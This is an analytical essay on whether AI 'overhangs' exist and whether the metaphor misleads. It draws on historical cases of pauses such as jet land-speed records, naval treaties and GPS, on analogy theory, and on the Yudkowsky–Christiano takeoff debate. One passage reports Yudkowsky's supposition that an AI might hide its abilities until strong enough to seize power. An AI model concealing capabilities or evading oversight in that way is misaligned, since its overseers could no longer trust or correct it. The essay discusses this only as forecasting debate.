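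A stock of mostly harmful mutations can still help a population if conditions change enough. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* cites an experiment on RNA molecules that act as enzymes. In that experiment, populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times as fast as populations with little.

### The same four questions

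| | What had accumulated? | What held it back? | What released it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drais's two-wheeler | Materials and wheel-making skill | Apparently, the lack of an idea | One inventor with free time | A two-year fad, then decades of redesign |
| New York subway | Proven methods and crowded streets | Disagreement over who would pay for it and run it | Public pressure | About a decade |
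| Fish oil for Raynaud's | 59 articles | Nobody had connected them | Swanson's reading | About two years to a small trial |
| Human culture | Perhaps nothing, since learning was lost at death | Poor ways of passing knowledge on | Better teaching, or culture itself | Probably thousands of years |
| Hidden mutations | Genetic variation with no visible effect | Hsp90, at least partly | Heat or a faulty gene | One or two generations |

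A change that takes a few thousand years is slow for people but very fast for wild animals, which can adapt to human hunters and farmers mostly by evolving. The fly defects appeared within a generation, but selection could remove the harmful ones almost as quickly. Londoners could have watched the whole New York dispute and the construction that followed without needing to respond.

New Yorkers were also the only people in these cases who could see in advance what they were missing, and after forty years they still didn't know when they would get it. In the other cases, the stock was identified only after people had begun to draw on it, so late inventions are a poor guide to how often overhangs lead to rapid change. Historians notice the flying shuttle because Kay eventually made one, but they have no list of equally simple machines that nobody has thought of yet.

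## Whether technologies surge after a pause

A technology that people were already improving leaves better records than one nobody had thought of. If a war or a law stopped the improvement for some years, the records should show how quickly it resumed. People who worry about pausing AI expect a surge afterwards, so Jeffrey Heninger looked for earlier surges of this kind. He concluded in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, that there were none.

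He was looking for a particular sequence:

1. Some measure of a technology improves along a clear trend.
2. An exogenous pause begins, meaning that something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, stops the improvement.
3. An important input, such as engines for cars, keeps getting better.
4. The pause ends, and the better input produces catch-up growth, which brings the technology quickly back towards its old trend.

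Suppose a machine's output rises by 10 a year and then stays at 100 for five years. If output is 160 one year after growth resumes, it has fully caught up with its earlier trend, but if it is only 110, it has resumed its old pace and remains five years behind.

Heninger took his data from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of them giving a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own study of discontinuities added 21 case studies. He looked through several hundred graphs in all, and also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and then allowed again.

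### The near misses

The closest match to a surge after a pause was the land speed record. It climbed through the 1920s and 1930s and stopped in 1939. There was a new record in 1947 but no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

In 1963 the American driver Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at more than 407 miles an hour, beating a record that had stood for 16 years (Michigan Public, 2024). The next year, one rival jet car reached 413 and then another reached 434. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* gives the rate of improvement as 1.8 miles an hour per year before this point and 164 after. At the old rate, going from 413 to 434 would have taken nearly 12 years.

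This looks like catch-up growth, but it lasted only about two years, did not quite reach the old trend line and gave way to another long stall. The war is also a poor explanation for most of the wait, since it ended 18 years before Breedlove's run. Heninger suggests that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more to armies or businesses. The rules probably discouraged this too, since the sport's governing body required the engine to drive the wheels. It at first treated Breedlove's record as unofficial, and did not agree to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels until December 1964.

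Optical fibre produced the graph that looks most like the predicted surge after a pause. The graph shows how much data a cable can carry multiplied by how far. Progress stopped in 1985 and jumped back to its trend about five years later. The pause came from a hard engineering problem, not a ban. Each generation of cable design eventually reached its limits, and most moves to the next generation needed one big change, but this one needed three that had to work together. Somebody who saw only the graph could easily mistake this for an overhang. The energy of particle accelerators also rose quickly after each new design, then slowly once engineers had got most of what they could out of it.

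America's prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, is a better test in principle. Factories in general became much more efficient in those years, and other countries went on producing alcohol, so American brewers and distillers might have restarted with far cheaper methods. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after. He found that people drank less after repeal than before the ban, which doesn't suggest that costs had collapsed. This is weak evidence, because repeal came during the Depression and many people had presumably lost the habit.

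Nuclear power has never had its restrictions lifted, so Heninger uses it to show what people expect would happen if they were. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules pushed construction costs up. Supporters say lighter rules could cut those costs tenfold, to their earlier level. If the trend of 1963–66 had continued to the present, reactors would be about a million times cheaper than they are, and no supporter predicts a drop that large.

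The millionfold figure is a bit unfair to the overhang idea. It extrapolates from four years of data to assume that costs would have fallen by about 18% a year from 1966 to 2023, even though the price of steel and concrete limits how far they can fall. Heninger himself doubts that the trend would have lasted. One reader of his study thought nuclear power did have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But most of the workers and suppliers who would build them are gone, so this reader expected a slow restart followed by faster growth.

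### Warships after the naval treaties

Another reader proposed a case that Heninger had not considered. The Washington Treaty of the 1920s restricted the great powers' battleships and aircraft carriers. It lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and within a decade the United States had by far the largest fleet in its history. Aircraft had improved enormously in the meantime, which made carriers much more useful. Official counts appear in Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels* (2017):

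| Ships in the US Navy | July 1923 | September 1937 | 7 December 1941 | August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 18 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| Fleet carriers | 0 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| Escort carriers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71 |
| Cruisers | 13 | 27 | 37 | 72 |
| Destroyers | 103 | 111 | 171 | 377 |

The reader counted each escort carrier, a smaller type, as 0.3 of a fleet carrier and calculated that American carrier strength had grown more than eightfold during the war. With the official counts, it grew from 7.3 to 49.3, or nearly sevenfold, which would still have been an unwelcome surprise for Japanese planners.

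Heninger found that data on the total tonnage of each navy seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then convinced him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also argued that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation, not on technology.

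The official counts are more reliable, and they support him on that last point. The navy had 153 surface warships in September 1937, 225 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and 833 at the end of the war, counting small escorts but not carriers. That number grew by 47% in the four years before the attack, and then by 270% in less than four years of fighting. Big ships take years to build, so some that arrived during the war must have been ordered before the attack. But Congress ordered them as war approached, and it would probably have done so even without an earlier treaty.

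The treaty was also probably not what limited the navy's size. The navy was still smaller than the treaty allowed in 1934, when Congress passed an act that authorised building up to treaty strength but did not provide the money.

### Three explanations, and whether they fit AI

Heninger offers some reasons, which he calls speculative, why surges after a pause are hard to find. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the people who won the ban are still there when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer and weaker.

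His example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to such experiments because of the possible dangers. Scientists met the following year at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

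An AI pause could end the same way, with safety rules replacing the ban, which would make any surge smaller. But Heninger's argument is mostly about laws within one country, and an agreement between rivals can collapse when one of them leaves, as Japan did. He also cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on close US state referendums, which found that about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later.

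His next explanation is that new technologies depend on promises of future success. After a ban, investors no longer expect the technology to be the next big thing, so they put their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Money might return quickly, but skilled people would take longer.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar case. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after working for about a month. The next working cable came eight years later, and most of the delay seems to have been due to a lack of support. Progress still resumed abruptly, as short messages that had taken more than a week by ship could again be sent by wire.

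This explanation fits AI less well than it did in 2023. Heninger had in mind technologies that do not yet make money, but the large AI developers now have many paying customers. If training were paused, they would still have products to sell and a reason to keep their staff. This reasoning would not apply to a long ban on all AI work.

Heninger also argues that builders of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so jet engines would have improved at the same rate even if nobody had built those cars. AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Heninger and RobertM both argue that a ban on AI would therefore slow improvements in chips too.

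Heninger imagines a five-year ban. If the computation a dollar buys kept growing at a normal rate of 1.4-fold a year, it would grow 5.4-fold during the ban, but only 2.3-fold if lost sales halved the pace of improvement. This slowdown applies much more to a complete ban on AI than to a cap on training.

In a comment on the study, a reader of AI Impacts suggested that AI might still be different. Progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, which a pause stops, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by computation, which would keep getting cheaper. This argument has some merit, but at the growth rates used earlier for a three-year pause, five years of cheaper chips would provide only about six months of ordinary progress.

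### How many pauses were there to study?

If governments seldom lift bans, there are few chances to see what happens when they do. The strength of the evidence from the several hundred graphs depends on how many of them contain a clear trend, then a pause imposed from outside, then an end to that pause. Heninger does not give this number.

An earlier list of his, AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), allows a rough guess. It covers 11 data series with 18 plateaus, which last 21 years on average. Four of these began during the Second World War:

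| Measure | Progress stopped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1939 | Jet cars broke records quickly from 1963 |
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 | No recovery by 1970, when the data end |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1943 | Progress resumed after five years |
| Brightest artificial light | 1943 | After 17 years, lasers raised it about ten billionfold by 1976 |

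Two other stalls, in the height people had flown and the length of bridges, began shortly before the war and lasted through it. War is a plausible cause of some of these stalls, but nobody has shown that it caused all six. Heninger lists regulation as a possible cause of plateaus in general but does not link it to any particular one. The laser's rise was far steeper than the jet cars', but it came from a new invention, so it isn't the catch-up growth he was looking for either.

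Suppose that a surge follows a fraction p of all exogenous pauses. The chance of finding no surge among n independent pauses is then (1 − p)ⁿ:

| How often a surge really follows | No surge in 3 pauses | No surge in 6 pauses | No surge in 20 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 73% | 53% | 12% |
| One time in three | 30% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| One time in two | 13% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

If none of the roughly six usable pauses had been followed by a surge, that would be decent evidence against surges following half of all pauses, but almost no evidence against their following one in ten. In fact, land speed is at least a partial example of a surge. Heninger concludes that overhang should not be the default expectation after an AI pause, though it remains plausible enough to worry about. The data can support that conclusion, but not the "No" at the top of his page if readers take it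 to mean that surges don't happen.

One reader suggested finding more cases by looking for important inputs whose prices fell quickly after their patents expired. A patent is an outside restriction that, unlike most bans, reliably ends. The drawback is that everybody knows the expiry date in advance and can prepare for it.

### Switching off the error in GPS

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one, a policy it called Selective Availability. On 1 May President Clinton ordered it to end at midnight. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* shows errors shrinking within a minute or two, simultaneously at stations from Alaska to Antarctica.

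| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Radius containing 95% of readings at a fixed station in Kentucky | 45.0 metres | 6.3 metres |
| Accuracy for ordinary users, according to the White House | About 100 metres | 20 metres or better |

The Kentucky radius shrank by a factor of seven, so the area where a user might be standing shrank about fiftyfold. The station had better equipment than a hiker would carry, which is partly why its figures are lower than the White House's. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability*, which the government updated in 2001, told users that their existing receivers should already be more accurate without any modification. The White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), put the number of users at more than 4 million.

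Some GPS users noticed little change when the deliberate error stopped. Surveyors and ships' crews who needed high accuracy had been using differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known position broadcasts corrections. The Coast Guard's version was already accurate to between 1 and 3 metres and did not improve much. People who had found no way round the restriction gained the most.

The GPS case was an overhang, and it ended very suddenly. It does not contradict Heninger, because he was asking about technologies whose development had stopped. GPS was fully developed, with satellites in orbit and receivers in people's cars and boats, and only a deliberate error in the signal limited its accuracy. Breedlove had a jet engine but still needed a car that would stay on the ground. He said that above about 375 miles an hour the tyres began to slide on a film of air. An engine builder could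 not have solved that problem in advance.

The uses of GPS also developed more slowly than its signal improved. Before the improvement, a car's navigation system could not always identify which of two parallel highways the car was on. That problem disappeared overnight, but manufacturers still had to design and sell products that depended on the more accurate signal. The White House expected the market to double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion.

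AI could have both kinds of pause. If a government made Larkfield withdraw its bookkeeping model for two years, customers could have it back within minutes of the ban ending. If the government instead forbade Larkfield to train a successor, the company would need months after the ban ended to train, fix and test one. If a rule let developers train new models but not release them, finished models would accumulate, and lifting the rule could bring a change as abrupt as the one to GPS.

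GPS is also a partial exception to Heninger's rule that restrictions linger. The government stopped degrading the signal worldwide once the military had learned to degrade it in one region at a time, so a narrower restriction replaced a broad one, somewhat as at Asilomar. The broad restriction did not return. According to *Selective Availability*, the government decided in 2007 to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to impose it.

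### Where jumps do come from

Few of the jumps in AI Impacts' wider survey came after a pause, and Heninger notes that jumps more often follow a period of accelerating growth. The survey found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in its 38 trends, though many were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Twelve of the trends had at least one clear jump equal to at least a century of progress. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in a given year, or 2% over twenty years.

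These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked promising cases from about ninety suggestions, as AI Impacts (2019) explains. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimated that about four of 50 technologies had a large, clear jump. A reply suggested that even four might be too many.

Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. One reason may be that a determined person can push one feature to an extreme and neglect the rest. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. A jump in one AI benchmark would likewise be less surprising than a jump in how useful AI is overall.

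Some of the largest jumps had causes that are easy to identify. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them. In 1987 a new family of materials raised the highest temperature at which anything could conduct electricity without resistance to over 90 kelvin, from around 30 a year earlier. Jumps like these often began a period of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump.

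Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only short distances. For 16 years aeroplanes got faster without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because their limited range left their speed unused. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

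The first non-stop transatlantic flight may also well be the example Heninger was looking for, although his study does not discuss it. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the crossing and suspended it during the First World War. Aircraft kept improving, several teams prepared to fly as soon as the war ended, and the winners used a modified bomber. However, there was no earlier trend to compare the flight with, since nobody had flown the Atlantic non-stop before the war.

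Long-range missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft on that route in 1945 had managed 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and the required speed followed from simple physics.

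## Whether the metaphor clarifies or misleads

Forecasts about AI overhangs are seldom as exact as a forecast about long-range missiles could have been, partly because forecasters use "overhang" to mean different things.

Before he wrote *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because people could train such an AI on very little hardware if their methods were good enough. Suppose training one would take 10³⁰ operations with today's methods and 10²² with the best possible methods. If the world's AI chips can perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, they either fall short by a factor of 100 or have a millionfold surplus, depending on which methods the speaker has in mind. For forecasting, Stein-Perlman would rather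 know how much hardware a developer uses and how much it could use.

One reader tried to defend the term by suggesting that "overhang" could refer to the chance that researchers are one or two easy insights away from building AGI with far less compute than today's largest training runs use. The reader conceded that this definition was fuzzy, since even somebody who knew every possible AGI design would not know how long researchers would take to find one.

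A longer reply proposed two terms. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could invent an algorithm that reaches AGI before developers have enlarged their training runs as far as they can. A post-AGI overhang is the extra intelligence that the first AGI could get from the compute that created it by improving its own software. An AGI that came early would have used less compute, so it would have less to gain. The writer wondered whether Altman had meant this when he linked an early AGI to a small overhang. Stein-Perlman agreed that both terms could be useful. But the writer had first defined the post-AGI overhang as a gap in compute, and changed it to a gap in intelligence only after somebody asked what the original sentence meant.

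Another reader listed seven things they used "overhang" to talk about, and suspected they had forgotten some. The list included whether a few hackers in a garage could beat the top hundred laboratories, and whether limits on compute would change the course of AI research. An overhang might cause or affect these things, so someone could agree with every definition so far and still misunderstand this reader.

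"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the power needed to run it. In a comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader guessed that GPT-4 had needed about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The reader thought that much of what people call an overhang is really this gap. Stein-Perlman replied that this usage had become less common. He thought the gap was worth knowing about because a single training run could create an ability nobody had before and give a great deal of it to anyone with the model. But he doubted that a somewhat larger or smaller ratio should change anybody's decisions.

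The confusion matters in policy arguments, such as the claim that "a pause increases the overhang". Suppose governments stop all training of new models for three years, while factories keep making chips and people keep using existing models.

| Meaning of "overhang" | Does the pause increase it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Probably | More chips will exist when somebody writes the software |
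| Training-compute overhang | Yes, unless developers lose their money or chips | They could afford larger runs but may not start them |
| Hidden capability | Probably not | Testers have three more years with the same models |
| Unused capability | Probably not in the long run | Customers catch up, though testers may find new abilities for them to adopt |

A three-year pause would give businesses that barely use AI time to catch up. But a minister who heard the sentence from an engineer thinking about chips, and remembered OpenAI's report about those businesses, could conclude that the pause would leave them further behind.

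### How a comparison can support a conclusion

Even with a clear definition, somebody who talks about an overhang is comparing AI with something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument:

1. Two things are alike in certain known ways.
2. One of them has some further feature.
3. So the other probably has that feature too, or one like it.

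*Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and both might do more harm than good. This argument works only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that make regulation sensible.

Philosophers sort the points of comparison in an analogy into three groups, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose a climber compares AI to a ledge of snow above a path. The positive analogy is whatever the climber knows to be true of both, such as that something has built up over time. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as that snow is cold and melts in spring. The neutral analogy is everything about the snow that might or might not be true of AI. If the climber says that AI will come down all at once because snow does, that claim is part of the neutral analogy, and the comparison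 alone can't settle it.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed conditions for a good scientific analogy in 1966. The two things being compared should have observable similarities. In the familiar case, the shared features should help cause the feature that the argument attributes to the less familiar case. And nobody should have found an essential difference between the two. Physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change.

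Her critics think these conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He knew of no causal link between any of these properties and the attraction of electricity to sharp metal points, but he guessed that such points would attract lightning too and proposed an experiment. Critics also say that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. The fact that chips don't melt hardly matters if the climber wants to show only that AI might surprise people.

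In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explains how people understand analogies. Her example is close to an overhang. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to do work, and their different shapes and sizes don't matter. People carry over the relations between things, not their appearance. They also prefer relations that are connected to each other. Someone told that heat is like water is more likely to think of water leaking from a punctured tank than of a tank with a lid, because the puncture causes the leak.

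That preference probably makes the overhang metaphor more persuasive than it should be. A listener who accepts that AI has unused capacity and that something is holding it back already has part of a causal story, and will tend to complete it with a sudden fall. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls such additions "candidate inferences" and says people have to check them against what they know about the new subject.

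A closer analogy can make its conclusion less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that Mars might have simple life because microbes survive in frozen Antarctic lakes. Antarctica resembles Mars today more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but life was probably more likely then. Similarly, a complete ban on AI resembles a dam more than a cap on training runs does, because it holds everything back. But a complete ban would also take customers away from chip makers, which would make a surge afterwards less likely.

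The philosopher Paul Bartha suggests a more practical test. Whoever argues from an analogy should first explain exactly why the feature occurs in the familiar case, then look for any reason the same explanation could not hold in the new one. By this test, GPS is a fair comparison for a finished AI model that a law keeps off the market, but not for a model that nobody has trained.

Names can also lead people to the wrong comparison. Gentner describes an experiment in which people argued for a course of action and could draw on popular films they had seen. 70% used a film when the situation looked like a scene from it, but only 30% did when the situation had the same underlying structure and looked different. Somebody who searches for other overhangs will likewise easily find debt overhang, although it works quite differently. Hidden mutations in fruit flies are a much closer match but harder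 to find by name, because biologists call the protein that hides them a capacitor.

### The ledge over the path

The image of a snow ledge suggests that all the snow is already there, that one thing holds it up, that it will fall suddenly, and that people are standing underneath. Some of these implications fit AI overhangs better than others.

The chips a company has bought exist, but the larger model it could train with them does not, and that model's abilities can only be forecast. A hidden capability is somewhere in between, because whether a model "already" has an ability depends on how much help people are allowed to give it. AI is also more worrying than an overhanging ledge of snow, because the ledge can fall only once, while a million people can use the same newly discovered ability every day.

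An overhang usually has more than one constraint holding it back. Jones considered four possible obstacles to a much larger training run and missed a fifth, the reluctance of the people who controlled the budgets. Firms that want to use AI often face several obstacles too. Removing one obstacle may have no visible effect, just as a ledge with four supports may stay up when it loses one. A forecaster who expected a sudden advance may then wrongly conclude that there was no unused capability.

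The metaphor also misleads because overhanging snow can fall by itself, while people have to work to release most AI overhangs. Developers must prepare data, connect chips and fix a model before they can sell it. Hidden abilities come closest to fitting the metaphor, because once somebody publishes a prompt that reveals one, anyone can paste that prompt into a chat window.

The metaphor is least reliable in implying that people underneath are in danger, because a capability overhang need not threaten anyone. Millions of drivers and hikers, for example, were simply pleased when GPS improved. Vincent, who used "capability overhang" to explain ChatGPT to readers of The Verge, remarked that the metaphor itself suggests the news may not be good, and went on to warn about spam and AI-written college essays. Clark's point about GPT-4's unknown misuses is a better reason for concern than the metaphor,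 and it would be equally true whatever he had called the unknown abilities.

### What people gain by looking for overhangs

Suppose two developers have released equally good models every year for five years. One uses every chip it can get, while the other has been buying extra chips and leaving them idle. Extending the trend in performance gives the same forecast for both, but somebody looking for an overhang will count the chips and notice that the second developer could enlarge its training much faster.

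The best argument for keeping the idea of an overhang is that performance can stay flat while one input improves a great deal, because performance reflects only what people have already done with their inputs. A person who followed only the transatlantic speed record before 1919 would have seen slightly faster ships and no sign of the aeroplane.

The idea has also led people to make claims that others could check. Hippke made such claims about chess hardware, and Davidson and colleagues made them about better prompts. Jones forecast enormous training runs and turned out to be wrong about the timing. Each specified a stock and a way of releasing it, so evidence could count against the claim. Without those details, the statement "we are in an overhang" is compatible with almost any future.

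### What the word lets people skip

An overhang is, by definition, a stock that could come into use quickly. Anyone who calls a stock an overhang has therefore already claimed this, and can't use the label as a reason to expect a jump. Chess programmers had years of surplus hardware but used it up gradually. It would be safer to call that hardware an unused stock, and to argue separately about how fast they could draw on it.

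The circle is easy to miss in debates about pausing AI, where people sometimes treat the word as a complete rebuttal. In one online exchange, a participant defended a narrower version of the argument. Governments might pause AI only after it had destroyed many jobs, by which time it would be close to automating AI research, and a small improvement in methods could then defeat the pause. A critic worked out what this requires:

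1. Governments would pause only in response to unemployment.
2. An AI that caused so much unemployment would be very close to automating AI research.
3. The pause would last long enough for the stock of compute to grow.
4. It would not last long enough for much progress on safety.

If each condition has even odds and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen. The conditions are probably not independent, and the other participant thought the two about unemployment were quite likely. But he was much less confident about the timing, and the critic pointed out that the terms of the pause would affect the odds. An overhang is a side effect of a pause, so anyone who thinks it outweighs the delay should have to show this for a particular proposal.

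People can also carry a feeling from one meaning of a term to another. "Overhang" sounded ominous to readers who had learned it from arguments about AI takeover, and OpenAI now uses it for customers who have not tried its data-analysis feature. The old meaning makes the new problem sound urgent, and the remedy is to buy more AI. "Adoption gap" would describe the same facts without sounding ominous. Conversely, an investor who has read only about unused products may take "overhang" to mean easy profits and miss a warning about a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has tested.

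### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the missing sales department

The disagreement about overhangs is part of an older disagreement about whether AI will advance smoothly. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this at length in late 2021, and Scott Alexander summarises their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. When he wrote, it was doubling about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, which people could hardly overlook, so they would have some warning before growth reached 100% a year. He still gave the alternative, a fast takeoff, about one chance in three.

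Yudkowsky answered that the economy might show no such warning. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, while an AI that could seize power would not need their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough. Either way, economic statistics would stay flat while AI capabilities grew. This is an overhang argument, although it depends on the AI's behaviour as well as on a stock of unused capability.

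He also pointed to the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unused for a long time. Alexander calls this an overhang and compares it to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano thinks AI companies want their products to be useful and will not leave such easy improvements unused.

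This reply suggests that a good question to ask about any supposed overhang is whether anybody had both a reason and the means to use the stock. Developers had both for the text of the internet, so they trained models on it before those models were as clever as people. But the question can't rule out overhangs, because at about the time of the debate researchers were only just discovering step-by-step prompting, an easy improvement that developers had apparently missed. Christiano could answer that few people were looking. He explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the same way, and expected fewer surprises once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers have since made commitments on that scale, but reasoning models still started above the earlier trend on several tests.

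Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as smooth. Suppose an AI's intelligence, on a scale where the average person scores 100, triples every year. A few specialists notice when it goes from 5 to 15, but everything changes when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate. In the comments, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from that trend when a model would become useful. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky cared about a measure other than text prediction or revenue, he could name it and Christiano would forecast that too.

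That demand is fair for anyone who warns of an overhang, but it doesn't fully answer Gwern, because people may learn only after the change which measure mattered.

Yudkowsky thought that when an AI improves itself, even a gradual change could have an abrupt effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 steps. If each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Alexander doubted that the comparison fits because discoveries, unlike neutrons, generally don't disappear, so even an AI's slow progress on its own design would add up.

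Alexander describes much of this debate as "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and they trade examples indefinitely. People can easily use examples of overhangs in the same way, since GPS supports one side and the New York subway supports the other.

The debate ended with a bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than his opponent did. A bet between people whose estimates are this close can shift opinion only a little. If one person gives an event a 20% chance and the other gives it 10%, the result favours the first by two to one if the event happens, and the second by nine to eight if it doesn't. Alexander was also unsure how the Olympiad was connected to the speed of takeoff.

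### Whether to argue from analogies at all

By 2024 Barnett had tired of analogies about AI risk. He complained that people offer them as evidence when they only illustrate a view, and choose them to suit the conclusion. One AI researcher had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming and later tear your face off. Barnett asked why she had not picked a golden retriever. Both comparisons show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely.

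He accepted analogies as a way to explain or illustrate an idea. He also accepted that a comparison can serve as one example of a larger class, but said the person making it should then look for every relevant example, not just the vivid ones. Heninger's search through several hundred graphs comes much closer to this standard than a speech that mentions only nuclear weapons, even though the search gives no count of the suitable pauses.

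Some readers thought Barnett was asking too much. He had described his own picture of the future, in which AIs are helpful and fit smoothly into society, as a straightforward extrapolation. One reader replied that this picture also rested on intuition rather than an explicit model, and that even "straightforward" is a metaphor. The reader added that someone who offers an analogy at least reveals their argument. Another reader said most people need something concrete, and suggested giving a rival analogy alongside the preferred one and explaining why the rival fits less well.

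That suggestion would improve most writing about overhangs. For example, someone who compares the end of an AI pause to the night GPS improved should also mention the long wait for Breedlove's jet car and explain which is the closer match.

Public officials have an extra reason to be careful with metaphors. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to an environmental pollutant. Maas argues that metaphors affect which technologies people invent, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions politicians consider and how judges apply the law. He does not want to ban metaphors and doubts that anyone could.

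Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" group was more likely to recommend tougher policing, while the "virus" group put more weight on measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred policing. A metaphor may therefore tip a close decision without changing many firmly held views.

Maas warns that any analogy hides the others people could have used, may leave out an important feature or add a false one, and can stop people from understanding a technology on its own terms. An analogy can also be accurate about one thing and misleading about another. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they reproduce patterns in text. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts this as a description of the goal of their training, but not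 of everything the trained models can do. Similarly, "overhang" may accurately describe 100,000 idle chips without helping much to predict what happens when somebody switches them on.

The meaning may also keep changing. Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, catalogued AI metaphors in August 2024 and found little more than a year later that the popular ones had shifted. As Maas points out, courts often give a legal term its ordinary meaning, and experts may mean something else by it. If a law required a regulator to "prevent a capability overhang" without defining the term, the regulator might have to limit chips, test models more thoroughly or help small businesses subscribe to ChatGPT.

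### One case from each kind

The four questions from the school laptop example let readers compare cases without relying on the picture of a ledge. "Partly" in the table usually means that people had some of what they needed, or that several things stood in the way. The last column is the hardest to judge, because a fast release matters only if somebody has to react to it. For example, shoppers in 1948 could enjoy full shops immediately, but the central bank struggled with rising prices for months.

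| Case | Had an unused stock built up? | Did one constraint hold it back? | Could somebody remove that constraint at will? | Was the release too fast for people to keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School laptops (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the supplier | Yes |
| Hoarded goods in West Germany, 1948 | Yes | Partly: bad money and price controls | Yes, the authorities | Partly |
| Old PCs and better chess programs | Yes | Partly: many separate improvements | No, programmers had to invent them | No |
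| Training runs after GPT-3 | Yes, mostly money | No | Partly | No, it took almost three years |
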